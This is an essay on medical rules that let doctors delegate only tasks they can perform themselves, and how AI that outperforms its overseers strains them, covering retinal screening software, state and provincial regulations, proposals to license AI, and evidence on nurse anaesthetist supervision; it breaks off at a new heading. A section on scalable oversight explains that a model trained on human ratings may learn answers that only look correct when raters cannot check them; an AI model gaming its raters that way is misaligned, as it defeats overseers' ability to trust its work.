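# Delegation rules that require a competent overseer, applied to AI that exceeds its overseers

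## What the competence rule says and why AI strains it

A competence rule allows a person to delegate only tasks that he or she can perform competently. Medical regulators in several places use such rules to limit what doctors may hand to nurses, assistants and technicians. AI strains these rules because people now want to give it work that they could not do themselves. For example, a family doctor may have many diabetic patients. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and patients can go blind without treatment, so someone has to photograph their retinas regularly and look for early damage. The doctor can take the photographs but cannot read them. An AI system can read them within seconds, which raises the question of whether she may use it.

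In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared IDx-DR, the first product to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the retinal image, as UPI (2018) reported. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in twelve months. In a trial on 900 primary care patients, it caught 87.2% of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest, according to Retinal Physician. The magazine counts three such systems with FDA clearance.

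Under a competence rule, the answer looks like no. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (CPSO), which regulates doctors in that Canadian province, requires physicians to delegate only acts "that they can perform competently". This rule appears in *Delegation of Controlled Acts* (1999), a policy last updated in May 2026, and applies to human delegates. The American Medical Association (AMA) extended the idea to software in policy it adopted in 2024 and reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026). That policy calls for a "qualified human" to intervene in clinical decisions that AI influences, defined as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI, which rules out a family doctor who cannot read a retina.

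### Four abilities in one requirement

A competence rule is meant to secure more than the delegator's ability to perform the task. The delegator, who hands over the task and stays responsible for it, may also need to be able to check whether the finished work is right, choose a reliable delegate, and take over or limit the damage when the delegate fails. Professional training usually supplies these four abilities together, so a rule that names one can secure most of the others. In ordinary life, people can easily have some of these abilities without the others.

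Someone who can pack parachutes well still cannot tell from the outside of a closed pack whether a stranger packed it properly. On her first day at a new club, she does not know which packers are careful, and once the jumper has left the plane, she cannot correct a mistake.

Most people cannot solve a very hard sudoku, do not know who could, and could not help a solver who got stuck. But they can check a completed grid in a minute or two, much as mathematicians can accept a machine-checked proof they could not have found.

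A tone-deaf piano owner cannot tune his piano, hear whether a tuner has done it well, or fix a bad tuning. But he can choose a tuner by calling a concert hall and asking which one it uses.

A tenant who knows nothing about wiring and doesn't know whether the landlord's electrician is competent can still step in by turning off the main switch when a socket starts to smoke.

The family doctor is closest to the piano owner. She cannot read the photographs herself and can barely check the software's reading. She can see that a photograph is blurred, but not that the software has missed a lesion. She relies mostly on the FDA and the people who ran the trial when choosing the software. She can step in by sending the patient to a specialist, but only if something prompts her to.

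In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) had staff at ten Danish general practices photograph patients' retinas and run the images through commercial software. Eye specialists also examined the 183 patients and found disease in the eyes shown in 19 of the 336 images. The software had passed 5 of those 19 as healthy. It had flagged 45 images, 31 of them wrongly. Staff had heard beforehand that the software would catch unusable photographs, but it caught none, while expert graders judged 18.6% of the photographs unreadable. Some staff had not checked image quality themselves because they trusted the software to do so. The specialists also noted other eye findings in 96 patients, including signs of cataract and glaucoma, which the software was not built to detect.

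The study is more useful as an example of how choosing a delegate goes wrong than as a guide to how well the best current systems read retinas. The software has been on sale since 2013 and only counts red lesions, the data come from 2022 and 2023, and with 19 diseased images the true detection rate could lie between about 51% and 88%. Krogh and colleagues had assumed that the product would transfer to general practice without adaptation, but its usual customers were opticians and eye clinics, which had better conditions and more practised staff. A delegator who relies on a track record needs to know that it comes from circumstances like her own, and nobody in a general practice was in a position to notice that this one did not.

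### Why ask for the ability to perform?

The most familiar defence of the rule is that a delegator has to judge the work, which requires being able to check it. Doing a task teaches people what its mistakes look like, so being able to do it is decent evidence of being able to check it. But the two abilities are different, as the parachute and sudoku examples show from opposite directions. The Ontario college also treats them as different, because it has a separate requirement that doctors review the records of patients whose care they delegated.

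Another reason to require competence is that patients may need rescuing. Dr. Reid, quoted on the policy in the college's magazine CPSO Dialogue (2020), said doctors should delegate only where they can mitigate the risks appropriately. Rescuing a patient requires the ability to step in, and taking over a half-finished procedure usually requires being able to perform it. But someone first has to notice the trouble, so the Pennsylvania Code bars doctors from delegating a service if recognising its complications takes knowledge that nonphysicians do not ordinarily have.

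Another reason for requiring competence is blame. It seems unfair to punish people for failing to prevent what they had no means of preventing, so delegators who answer for the work should have some control over it. They could get it by checking the work, choosing who does it or stepping in. They need not be able to do the work themselves, since a hospital that hires an unqualified surgeon deserves blame even if none of its managers can operate. When a doctor uses AI, it is not settled that the doctor is to blame for errors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US physicians, suggested in April 2024 that the boards hold clinicians liable rather than AI makers, as Healthcare Brew (2025) reported. The American Medical Association instead wants liability to fall on whoever can best know the risks and prevent the harm, and for autonomous systems it names the developer.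 If the developer is to blame, this reason does not support requiring the doctor to be able to do the work.

The last reason for the rule is financial. A licence lets a doctor charge for medical services, and without some limit the doctor could in effect rent it out by collecting fees for work he or she has never mastered. Ontario forbids delegation whose main purpose is monetary gain or the physician's convenience. Maryland's *Standards for the Licensed Physician Delegating to an Assistant* restrict doctors to delegating technical acts that are customary in their own practice. This is the only reason for the rule that strictly requires the doctor to be able to perform the delegated act. It is also the easiest to satisfy in other ways when the delegate is a machine. If the patient knows that software read the photograph and pays a price that reflects this, the patient has not been misled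 into paying for the doctor's mastery.

### The dilemma

For most of its purposes, then, the competence rule treats the ability to do a task as a proxy for some other ability. This causes few problems with human delegates, because doctors mostly delegate to people with less training than they have. But an AI can be more capable than the person delegating to it. If people may delegate only what they could do themselves, AI can help them do more work faster but can't give them abilities they lack. Letting them delegate more than that requires a way to tell good work from bad that doesn't depend on their own competence.

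Keeping the rule means giving up some of the benefits of AI. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) followed 3,745 adults with diabetes at the primary care sites of Johns Hopkins Medicine, and found that more at-risk patients reached eye care where an AI system did the screening. The comparison adjusted for differences between patients but was observational, so it does not prove that the software caused the improvement. Still, a clinic that had to keep someone on hand who could read retinas would lose most of the reason for using the system. Dropping the rule means that errors can go unnoticed, as in the Danish practices, where five diseased images passed as healthy and nobody on site could have known.

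Legal scholars have met the same problem in laws that require a human to oversee AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) discusses a point made by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, that there is something circular about relying on humans to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance. The paper also reports that human oversight scales worst for tasks that are easy to perform but hard to verify. This is awkward for the competence rule, because such tasks pass it, while the sudoku fails it even though anyone can check the solution.

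The first half of the dilemma is slightly overstated, since enough speed can amount to a new ability. A historian who can read any one old letter still cannot read ten million, so getting the contents of all of them provides something that no amount of personal competence could. Whether a competence rule allows this depends on whether "the task" is reading one letter or reading the whole archive. Either way, the historian cannot check ten million readings, and time spent on review reduces the gain.

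### Where AI has passed its overseers

This matters because, at least in medicine, we can no longer safely assume that AI is worse than the people overseeing it. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the venture investor Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five basic cognitive tasks: gathering relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. In the text that Khosla Ventures hosts, they add that a human who corrects the AI is likely to make its results worse. Khosla has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in May in a *BMJ* journal, also notes that AI systems alone can beat people with access to the same systems on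 complex medical reasoning tasks.

A doctor's work includes more than reasoning tasks. John Whyte, the head of the AMA, said in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cited medicine's decades of experience with measuring and improving the quality of care as a reason for caution. In April 2026, a study in *Science* tested a language model on physicians' reasoning tasks. A critic quoted by Medical Brief pointed out that the study gave no information about which patients the AI was worse at diagnosing. An overseer needs this information to know when to distrust the system, and an average score doesn't provide it.

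AI abilities are also uneven in a way that human abilities mostly are not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call them "jagged" in the *International AI Safety Report*. In February, the leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. These examples may be out of date, since particular failures tend not to last. The unevenness is a problem for anyone who wants to select a competent AI instead of checking its work. In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA raised the idea of a "competency assessment" for medical devices that use generative AI, inspired in part by how physicians train and qualify. An examination works for physicians partly because a candidate who can answer the hard questions can almost always handle the easy ones too. Examiners would have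 to test an AI on the easy ones separately.

### Human ratings and scalable oversight

AI developers face the dilemma earlier than doctors do, because they need human judgement to train their systems. In a common method, people compare a model's answers and mark the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these ratings, and the developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The method works to the extent that the raters can check the answers. Where they cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the model gets the same reward for both and may learn to produce whichever is easier.

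Scalable oversight is research on how people or weaker models can supervise AI systems that outperform them on the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the term's meaning has changed. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were using it to mean supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the later meaning.

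Most proposed methods try to let overseers check work they could not do themselves. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges the arguments without having to solve the underlying problem. Other researchers train models to assess each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, or build chains of reward models in which each supervises another, with human judgement at the end. Developers can also have an AI system do some of the rating according to written principles, which saves human effort but leaves open who checks the rater. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate, step-by-step assessment and chains of reward models for AI systems that act on their own. Step-by-step assessment has done best in mathematics, where each step has a checkable answer, but the steps in much other work have no such answer.

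*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that two oversight methods, debate and giving weaker overseers more computing power, might not scale to superhuman systems. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* found progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

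## Doctors who may delegate only what they can do themselves

Medicine has some of the plainest competence rules. In a teaching case from the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which gives doctors legal help, a nurse called Daniel wants to inject Botox for cosmetic purposes but has no authority to do so. He asks Kate, a family doctor he knows, to write the order and offers her 10% of the proceeds. Kate declines because she has never injected Botox or fillers and has no doctor-patient relationship with the people he would treat.

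Injections are well within a family doctor's scope of practice, but Kate lacks experience with this particular injection, and the CMPA considers that enough to rule out delegating it. This would be true even if Daniel had injected thousands of faces elsewhere.

### Ontario's policy and the reasons for it

Ontario law reserves certain risky procedures, called controlled acts, for members of particular health professions. A doctor who delegates one temporarily extends her authority to someone who doesn't have it. The CPSO policy calls delegation "a physician extender, not a physician replacement" and describes the acts that a doctor can perform competently as those within her scope of practice. That description is imprecise, since Kate's scope of practice includes injections and she still can't do this one. The CMPA reads the requirement as covering both scope of practice and personal experience.

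Other clauses in the same policy already cover choosing delegates, checking their work and stepping in, so it isn't obvious what the competence clause adds. Doctors must take reasonable steps to ensure that delegates have the knowledge, skill and judgement for the act. They must also monitor delegates and review patient records. They must normally be on site, with exceptions such as when the risk is low or another doctor is there to help, and they must have a plan for adverse events.

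The college didn't explain the competence clause when it revised the policy in March 2026, after a consultation that drew 80 responses. Its briefing to the board gave reasons only for other changes, such as clarifying on-site supervision and cutting duplicated provisions (CPSO, 2026). The public announcement, *Updated Professional Obligations* (CPSO Dialogue, 2026), named cosmetic clinics and virtual care as places where unsupervised practice was a growing worry. This suggests the college was worried about doctors renting out their licences, which a competence clause helps to prevent.

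The closest thing to a stated reason is an older instruction, reported in CPSO Dialogue. In 2020 the college told doctors to reduce the risks of delegation until the patient was at no greater risk than if the doctor had not delegated. This comparison is easiest to make when the doctor would otherwise do the job herself. If she can't, the alternative is that the patient goes without or goes elsewhere. And if the delegate is better at the job than the doctor, delegating can lower the risk, which satisfies the college's reason even when it breaks the rule that doctors delegate only what they can do themselves.

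One could reply that the risk depends on more than how well the delegate performs the act. A nurse may inject Botox better than the doctor and still be worse at treating a severe allergic reaction ten minutes later. That is a good reason to have a doctor nearby who can treat allergic reactions, but not to require that she be good at injecting Botox.

The college has also accepted other safeguards in place of a doctor's personal involvement. The March version required doctors to assess new patients before delegating or within two business days, with an exception for emergency departments. Two months later the college extended the exception to all hospital care, reasoning that hospitals already have significant safeguards and clinical oversight, according to CPSO Dialogue's *Updated Delegation of Controlled Acts Policy* (2026). It did not exempt hospitals from the competence clause.

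Ontario already has human delegates who may be more skilled than the doctors delegating to them, because some doctors trained abroad have no Ontario licence and work under delegation. Under the college's guidance, the delegating doctor should not rely on foreign credentials and should assess these people as carefully as any other delegate. Suppose one of them spent twenty years as a surgeon. A family doctor could have her stitch cuts but not remove a gallbladder, however good she is at it, so the rule wastes any skills she has that the family doctor lacks.

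### Pennsylvania's limit on what delegates may know

Pennsylvania's rule is more explicit about what it expects of delegates. Under section 18.402 of title 49, the Pennsylvania Code's *Delegation* rule, a doctor may delegate a medical service to a health care practitioner or technician on six conditions:

- The delegation fits accepted medical practice, as found in the literature, in teaching and in what practitioners commonly do.
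- No law governing the other practitioner's profession prohibits it.
- The doctor knows that the delegate has the education, training, experience and continued competency to do the work safely.
- The doctor has determined that delegating creates no undue risk for this particular patient.
- Someone has explained the arrangement to the patient, who does not object.
- The doctor takes responsibility for the service, including how the delegate performs it, and is available to help as the difficulty, the risk and the delegate's skill require.

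Paragraph (c) bars doctors from delegating a service that they are not "trained, qualified and competent to perform". Paragraph (b) bars them from delegating any service where either performing it or recognising its complications takes knowledge and skill "not ordinarily possessed by nonphysicians".

Together these rules let a doctor delegate only services that the doctor can perform and that don't require a doctor's knowledge. Paragraph (b) makes sense if the delegate knows less than the doctor. A patient might start to bleed internally, and the technician might miss signs that the doctor, who is in another room, would have recognised. If the technician were better than the doctor at spotting internal bleeding, requiring the doctor to perform the service would make the patient less safe.

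Paragraph (b) also applies to nonphysicians in general, not to the actual delegate, so a delegate's exceptional skill doesn't count. An AI system that spots complications most doctors miss would be most useful for the services that the paragraph forbids doctors to delegate. The medical board presumably didn't intend this, but if software counts as a nonphysician and most medical software comes to have a doctor's knowledge, then nonphysicians will ordinarily have that knowledge and the paragraph will forbid almost nothing.

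Pennsylvania could drop the competence rule without new legislation, because the rule comes from the state medical board. The underlying statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Delegation of duties to health care practitioner or technician*, gives doctors a general power to delegate and lets the board add limits. It doesn't require doctors to be able to perform the services they delegate.

### Texas and Ohio

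Texas law has no such requirement. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *General Authority of Physician to Delegate* (1999), a doctor may delegate any medical act to a qualified and properly trained person under the doctor's supervision, if a "reasonable and prudent physician" would think it sound to delegate that act. The delegating doctor must believe the person can perform the act properly and safely, and will do so in the customary manner. The doctor remains responsible for the act.

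The doctor's own ability can still matter in Texas, because a prudent doctor might refuse to supervise something she doesn't understand. But it is one consideration among several, and good evidence about the delegate could outweigh it. The Texas statute also lets the state medical board decide whether doctors may safely delegate a given act, so the board can be stricter than the statute.

Ohio limits delegation by both legal authority and competence. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Delegation of medical tasks* (2021) requires doctors to confirm that a task is within their authority before delegating it. A companion rule in the same code, *Prohibitions*, forbids delegating tasks beyond the doctor's "training, expertise, or normal course of practice". This competence rule is stricter than Ontario's in one respect, since a doctor who could do a task well but doesn't normally do it may not delegate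 it.

Ohio's list of what makes a task suitable to delegate is more unusual. Doctors must consider whether someone could do the task without medical judgement, complex observations or critical decisions, by following "exact, unchanging directions", with predictable results and no danger of immediate serious harm if it goes wrong. These criteria suit simple machines, like the automation of fifty years ago, better than current AI. An infusion pump that delivers a set dose every hour needs no medical judgement, but a system that diagnoses patients from their symptoms does, or at least does something that would require judgement from a person.

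The North Carolina Medical Board uses another test. Doctors there may delegate a task to an unlicensed worker only if a law specifically permits it or the delegation is "established by custom", which depends largely on what other doctors in the specialty do and find acceptable. This means the board doesn't have to list every medical task, but the test works badly for anything new, because a custom can form only after some doctors have started delegating without one.

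### Referral

The competence rule covers only delegation, so family doctors may still refer patients to specialists who are better than they are, and they do so every day. A family doctor who suspects a brain tumour may send the patient to a neurosurgeon even though she couldn't do the operation herself, tell a good operation from a mediocre one, or take over halfway through.

In *Delegation and referral*, Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) defines delegating as asking a colleague to provide care on your behalf, and referring as arranging for another professional or service to take over some or all of it. In North America the distinction usually depends on the other person's licence. Ontario's definition of delegation excludes controlled acts that another regulated professional already has authority to perform. Pennsylvania's paragraph (f) leaves licensed practitioners free to work within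 their own licences and mentions nurse anaesthetists, who matter when a surgeon cannot give the anaesthetic. The CMPA warns doctors against supervising people who don't need it, because the doctors may become liable for acts those people could have performed independently.

A worker's licence can matter more than their skill. In North Carolina, a properly trained doctor may perform acupuncture, and licensed acupuncturists may practise it without a doctor. But the doctor may not delegate it to an unlicensed worker, even one she supervises and believes to be qualified.

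Referral works because others do the jobs that the competence rule gives to the delegating doctor. A licensing body has examined the neurosurgeon and can suspend her, and she answers for her own operations. The family doctor only has to recognise that the patient needs a neurosurgeon and pick a suitable one. Together, the strict rules and the referral exception lead to a fairly sensible principle that whoever answers for a procedure should be able to perform it. The family doctor must be able to do what her assistant does because she answers for it.

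The British guidance also fits this pattern. Doctors who delegate properly answer for the decision to delegate, their instructions and the steps they take to keep the patient safe, but not for what the delegate does. So the GMC asks them to be confident in the delegate's skills but does not require them to have those skills themselves. Texas is the exception, because it holds doctors responsible for the delegate's acts without requiring them to be able to perform those acts.

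AI separates competence from responsibility. In the diabetes example, the software can do a retinal reading but can't be held responsible for it, and the family doctor who can be held responsible isn't able to do the reading.

### Delegate, tool or colleague?

As the rules are written, an AI system does not qualify as a delegate in any of the four places. Ontario defines delegation as granting authority to "another individual(s)". Texas requires a "qualified and properly trained person", and Ohio's rules are about unlicensed persons. Pennsylvania allows delegation to practitioners and technicians, and the definitions on FindLaw describe a technician as a "person" with technical expertise. New Brunswick is stricter. *Delegation of tasks*, a standard from its medical college (CPSNB), requires the delegate to hold a valid licence, work in the same establishment and accept the delegation.

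If a legislature added the words "or AI system" to each of these texts, the results would differ a lot. Texas would have a workable test, which is whether the system can do the task safely and whether a prudent doctor would delegate it. The requirement that the task be done in its customary manner might cause trouble for a while. Pennsylvania and Ontario would allow AI to do only what the doctor could have done, and Ohio would allow it to do mainly tasks that require no judgment.

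For now, regulators treat AI as a tool. The State of Oregon's *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence* calls it "a tool, or set of tools", whether it is a chatbot on a phone or a black box that suggests cancer treatments. In Ontario, CPSO's *Advice to the Profession* (2025) notes that no specific law or policy addresses AI and that the core expectations of doctors haven't changed. Doctors remain accountable for how they use AI and need to review everything it generates for accuracy and completeness.

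Doctors usually face lighter demands when something is classed as a tool. A doctor who orders a blood sodium test isn't expected to be able to measure sodium herself or check the machine's answer by hand. She relies on the laboratory to calibrate the machine, and she might repeat the test if the number looks absurd. Ontario's advice on AI is much stricter. It gives doctors a duty to review the output, so they must be able to check the work, though not to do it themselves. A doctor can do this with an AI scribe, which writes up a consultation, because she was in the room and can correct the note. But a family doctor can neither read a retinal image herself nor check an AI's reading of it.

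Calling AI a tool also keeps its use within the licensing laws. Virginia, for example, defines the practice of medicine as preventing, diagnosing and treating illness "by any means or method", and the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that this definition overlaps with much of what AI does. If the AI is an instrument, the person practising medicine is the doctor, who has a licence. The label becomes harder to defend as the doctor does less, and some AI systems now see patients or renew prescriptions.

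The exceptions in Ontario and Pennsylvania do not cover referring a patient to an AI system, because they apply only to licensed or regulated professionals. The British text allows referral to a "service", even an unregulated one, if the doctor is confident that systems are in place to verify its safety and quality. An AI screening service with good published results and regular audits could plausibly meet that condition. The doctor would still have to make sure that the patient knows who is responsible for their overall care and whom to contact with concerns, so a person or organisation would have to take responsibility for the software.

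### Kate and the robot

Now suppose that Kate gets an offer from a company with a robot. NextMotion's *A new chapter opens in the aesthetic industry* already advertises LENA, a robotic arm with a depth-sensing camera that makes Botox injections by following a practitioner's plan of where to inject and how much. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Facial Injection Planning* (Radulesco, Ebode and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could draw up such plans accurately and safely. Imagine a future product that both plans and makes the injections, and causes fewer drooping eyelids than experienced injectors do.

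Whether Kate can delegate to Daniel depends on the place. Ontario's policy stops her, and Pennsylvania's paragraph (c) would too. Ohio's prohibition would stop her from delegating the injection to an unlicensed assistant. The Texas statute alone might let her delegate to Daniel if he were properly trained and a prudent doctor would agree, although state board rules could still forbid it. To delegate to him in Ontario, she would need to learn to inject, take the people on as her patients, supervise him properly, and have a better reason for the arrangement than her 10%.

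The delegation rules don't apply when Kate uses the robot, because she isn't delegating to another person. The injection is her own act, performed with a tool, and she has to be competent at it. If that only means operating the robot correctly, an afternoon's training might be enough, and she could use a machine for a job that she may not give to an expert nurse. This would be odd, since Daniel, unlike the robot, can notice that a patient looks unwell and call her. If she has to be able to inject by hand, only people who don't need the robot could use it, and by the same logic she should not order sodium tests, which she can't do by hand.

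A middle position is more sensible. Kate should know which patients are unsuitable, recognise when an injection has gone wrong, and be able to treat the problem or quickly find someone who can. She could learn this without becoming good at injecting. But then she would be just as fit to oversee Daniel, and the competence rule would still forbid it. It's hard to see why a doctor should need more skill to use a nurse who outperforms her than to use a machine that does.

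Kate can avoid the question by sending the patient to a dermatologist who uses the robot. The dermatologist can inject and judge the robot's plan, and is accountable for the result. Sending the patient to a clinic where only the robot knows how to inject would just move the problem to that clinic's doctors. CPSO Dialogue reminded Ontario medical directors who delegate controlled acts in cosmetic clinics that they are accountable for safe delegation.

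### Giving AI a licence of its own

Some people want to solve this by licensing the AI, giving it its own scope of practice like a nurse practitioner's. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a proposal in which the AI would retake updated benchmarks every year for each competence. Local overseers could withdraw a privilege or switch the model off if it fell below set thresholds, and "digital boards" could put it on probation. A doctor could then use the system as she uses a specialist, relying on its licence instead of her own skill.

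Advocacy groups have drafted similar bills. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) compares AI to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also entered medicine through supervised practice. It would require a supermajority vote for any rule restricting what AI may do, which the institute presents as protection against doctors trying to limit competition. The requirement would also make it harder for a regulator to respond to a real safety problem. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), defines a supervised kind of clinical AI whose licensed human overseer "retains intervening ability". This definition requires the overseer to be able to step in, rather than to be able to perform the task. The bill also defines a fully autonomous kind that needs no human supervision of individual cases.

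These are proposals, and most of the institutions they need don't exist yet. A working group in the State of Utah listed gaps in regulation, including the lack of any framework for AI competency, scope or oversight and the lack of a standard way to report near misses. The comparison with nurse practitioners also has a weakness. A nurse would lose her livelihood if she lost her licence, so she has a reason to be careful and to call for help when a case is beyond her ability. Suspending an AI system's licence gives the software no such reason, so the penalty would have to fall on the company that makes it or the clinic that runs it.

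## Surgeons who supervise anaesthetics they could not give

American hospitals already employ nurses with the sort of licence these proposals would give AI. Nurse anaesthetists are registered nurses with further training who put patients to sleep for surgery, keep them breathing and wake them up. Some work in hospitals with no anaesthesiologist, a doctor who specialises in anaesthesia. The surgeon then supervises them, although most surgeons couldn't give the anaesthetic themselves. Ontario's competence rule would not let these surgeons delegate the anaesthetic, but the US government has long allowed the arrangement.

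### What the surgeon's supervision consists of

Hospitals must meet certain conditions to take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. One of these, section 482.52 of title 42, *Condition of participation* (2021) in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists who may give an anaesthetic. The list includes anaesthesiologists and other doctors, as well as dentists, oral surgeons and podiatrists who qualify under state law. It also includes nurse anaesthetists, who must be supervised by either the "operating practitioner", usually the surgeon, or an anaesthesiologist who is immediately available. Anaesthesiologist's assistants must work under an anaesthesiologist. In critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, the eCFR names only the operating practitioner as the nurse's supervisor.

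So an overseer must be able to perform the task when supervising an assistant, but not when supervising a nurse. The surgeon has legal authority to give anaesthetics because the rule grants it to every doctor, including psychiatrists, subject to hospital policy. The surgeon would therefore qualify as a competent overseer under a rule that considered only legal authority.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has told hospitals when a supervising anaesthesiologist counts as immediately available. She must be in the same area and free to start hands-on treatment at once, according to *Scope of Anesthesia Services* (2014), a summary from the American Society of Anesthesiologists. There is no such definition for surgeons, and hospitals set their own policies. A surgeon in the middle of an operation would fail the anaesthesiologist's test because, although she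 is in the same area, she is not free to start treatment at once.

In practice the surgeon has some ability to step in but very little ability to check the nurse's work. The nurse chooses the drugs, places the breathing tube and adjusts the doses minute by minute. The surgeon decides that the patient needs the operation, warns the nurse about heavy bleeding, and can stop operating or call for help if the patient deteriorates. Someone qualified to give anaesthetics must assess the patient in the 48 hours before surgery and again within 48 hours afterwards, but that person can be the nurse.

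The requirement also depends on what the drugs are for. Under CMS guidance, a nurse anaesthetist needs no supervisor to give a woman in labour an epidural for pain, but does need one if the doctor decides that the woman needs full anaesthesia, for example for a caesarean.

### Opting out

In 1997 the agency proposed leaving supervision to state law, because it had no evidence to support a special federal requirement. It published a final rule doing this in January 2001, but delayed it and then withdrew it. A new proposal drew more than 28,500 comments. *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (CMS, 2001) set out the eventual compromise, which kept the federal requirement but let each state's governor opt out.

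To opt out, a governor must send CMS a letter attesting that the governor has consulted the state's boards of medicine and nursing, and that opting out is in the citizens' best interests and consistent with state law. CMS accepts the letter at face value, and the opt-out takes effect on submission. Nobody has to show that patients will be as safe after the opt-out. Montana's governor cancelled the state's opt-out in May 2005 and restored it in June.

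The American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology's (AANA) *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026) lists 27 states and Guam as having opted out by July 2026. Utah and Wyoming did so only for some small or rural hospitals. Becker's ASC Review's *The 27 states where CRNAs don't need physician supervision* (2026) reports that Vermont and Ohio were the latest, and that Ohio also replaced "supervision" with "collaboration" in its own law. In August, twelve medical organisations urged the mayor of Washington DC to keep the federal requirement, in a letter posted by AAOMS (2026), the oral surgeons' association. A month later, AANA's *Washington DC Removes Barriers to Timely Surgical Care* (2026) praised her for removing "antiquated barriers" to nurse anaesthetists' work.

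An opt-out removes only the federal requirement, so state law or hospital policy can still require supervision. The two professions disagree about how many states require it. AANA counts 45 states whose nursing and medical laws contain no physician "supervision" requirement. The count falls to 33 when it also considers requirements for "direction" and hospital licensing laws. ASA (2026) quotes one of its officials as writing that nearly all states require "supervision or other oversight". Both could be right, since a duty to collaborate with a surgeon is oversight but arguably isn't supervision.

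The difference mattered in California, which opted out in 2009. In 2024, inspectors still faulted a hospital there for treating nurse anaesthetists as independent practitioners with full authority to diagnose and prescribe, contrary to state law and the hospital's bylaws. The physicians' letter presents this as a sign of danger to patients, but the finding it quotes is about legal authority and doesn't show that the nurses gave worse anaesthetics. A later state law, in force since January 2026, specifies what nurse anaesthetists may do once a doctor, dentist or podiatrist has ordered anaesthesia, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

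### Does a competent overseer help?

In 2001 CMS promised that another federal agency would compare anaesthesia outcomes in states that opted out with outcomes elsewhere. Twenty-five years later, AANA says the study has not begun, to its knowledge. The evidence comes instead from researchers who used the hospital and billing records available to them.

*Anesthesiologist Direction and Patient Outcomes* (Silber and colleagues, 2000) used Medicare claims for elderly patients who had general or orthopaedic surgery in Pennsylvania between 1991 and 1994. An anaesthesiologist gave or directed the anaesthetic for 194,430 of them but not for the other 23,010. After adjustment for the patients' illnesses, procedures and hospitals, the odds of dying within 30 days were 8% higher without an anaesthesiologist, or 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Complications were equally common in the two groups,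 but among patients who had them, there were 6.9 more deaths per 1,000 without an anaesthesiologist.

In *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians*, Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) used Medicare records of 481,440 hospital stays from 1999 to 2005 to compare trends in the fourteen states that had opted out by 2005 with trends elsewhere. They found no evidence that opting out had increased deaths or complications.

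These studies made different comparisons, though people often cite them against each other. Pennsylvania had not opted out, so Silber's patients without an anaesthesiologist should still have had a surgeon or another doctor supervising. His study mostly compares an overseer who could perform the task with one who couldn't. Dulisse and Cromwell looked at what happened when states stopped requiring any overseer, which in hospitals without anaesthesiologists had been the surgeon. It could easily be true both that anaesthesiologists save some patients and that surgeons' supervision adds almost nothing.

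If Silber's result is real, it also suggests that the ability that matters is rescuing patients after something has gone wrong, since the anaesthesiologists' patients had just as many complications. Burns and colleagues found something similar in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), which studied anaesthesiologists directing several operations at once. Among 578,815 matched patients at 23 US hospitals, 5.06% died or had a major complication when the anaesthesiologist covered between one and two operations on average, compared with 5.75% at between three and four. These overseers could all perform the task, but they differed in how much attention they could give each patient. Busier anaesthesiologists may also work in busier hospitals, which matching doesn't fully correct for.

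Other large studies have found no difference. Negrusa and colleagues (2016), whom AANA cites to argue against supervision, studied about 5.7 million procedures and found roughly 8 anaesthesia complications per 10,000. The rate did not vary measurably with how much freedom state law gave nurse anaesthetists or with whether they worked with an anaesthesiologist. A systematic review, *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally*, includes a study of 1,141,641 obstetric patients at 369 hospitals in seven states. Nurse anaesthetists worked alone at 23% of the hospitals and anaesthesiologists alone at 39%, and mothers did not do systematically worse at the nurse-only hospitals.

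In a Cochrane review, Lewis and colleagues (2014) found six eligible studies, none of them randomised, and concluded that they could make no definitive statement about whether one type of anaesthetic care was better. AANA cites this review in a letter asking CMS to abolish the supervision requirement, but a lack of good evidence doesn't show that the types of care are equally safe. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a more recent review of British plans to use more non-doctors in anaesthesia, calls it "almost impossible" to establish the true outcome from the American studies.

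### Why the results conflict

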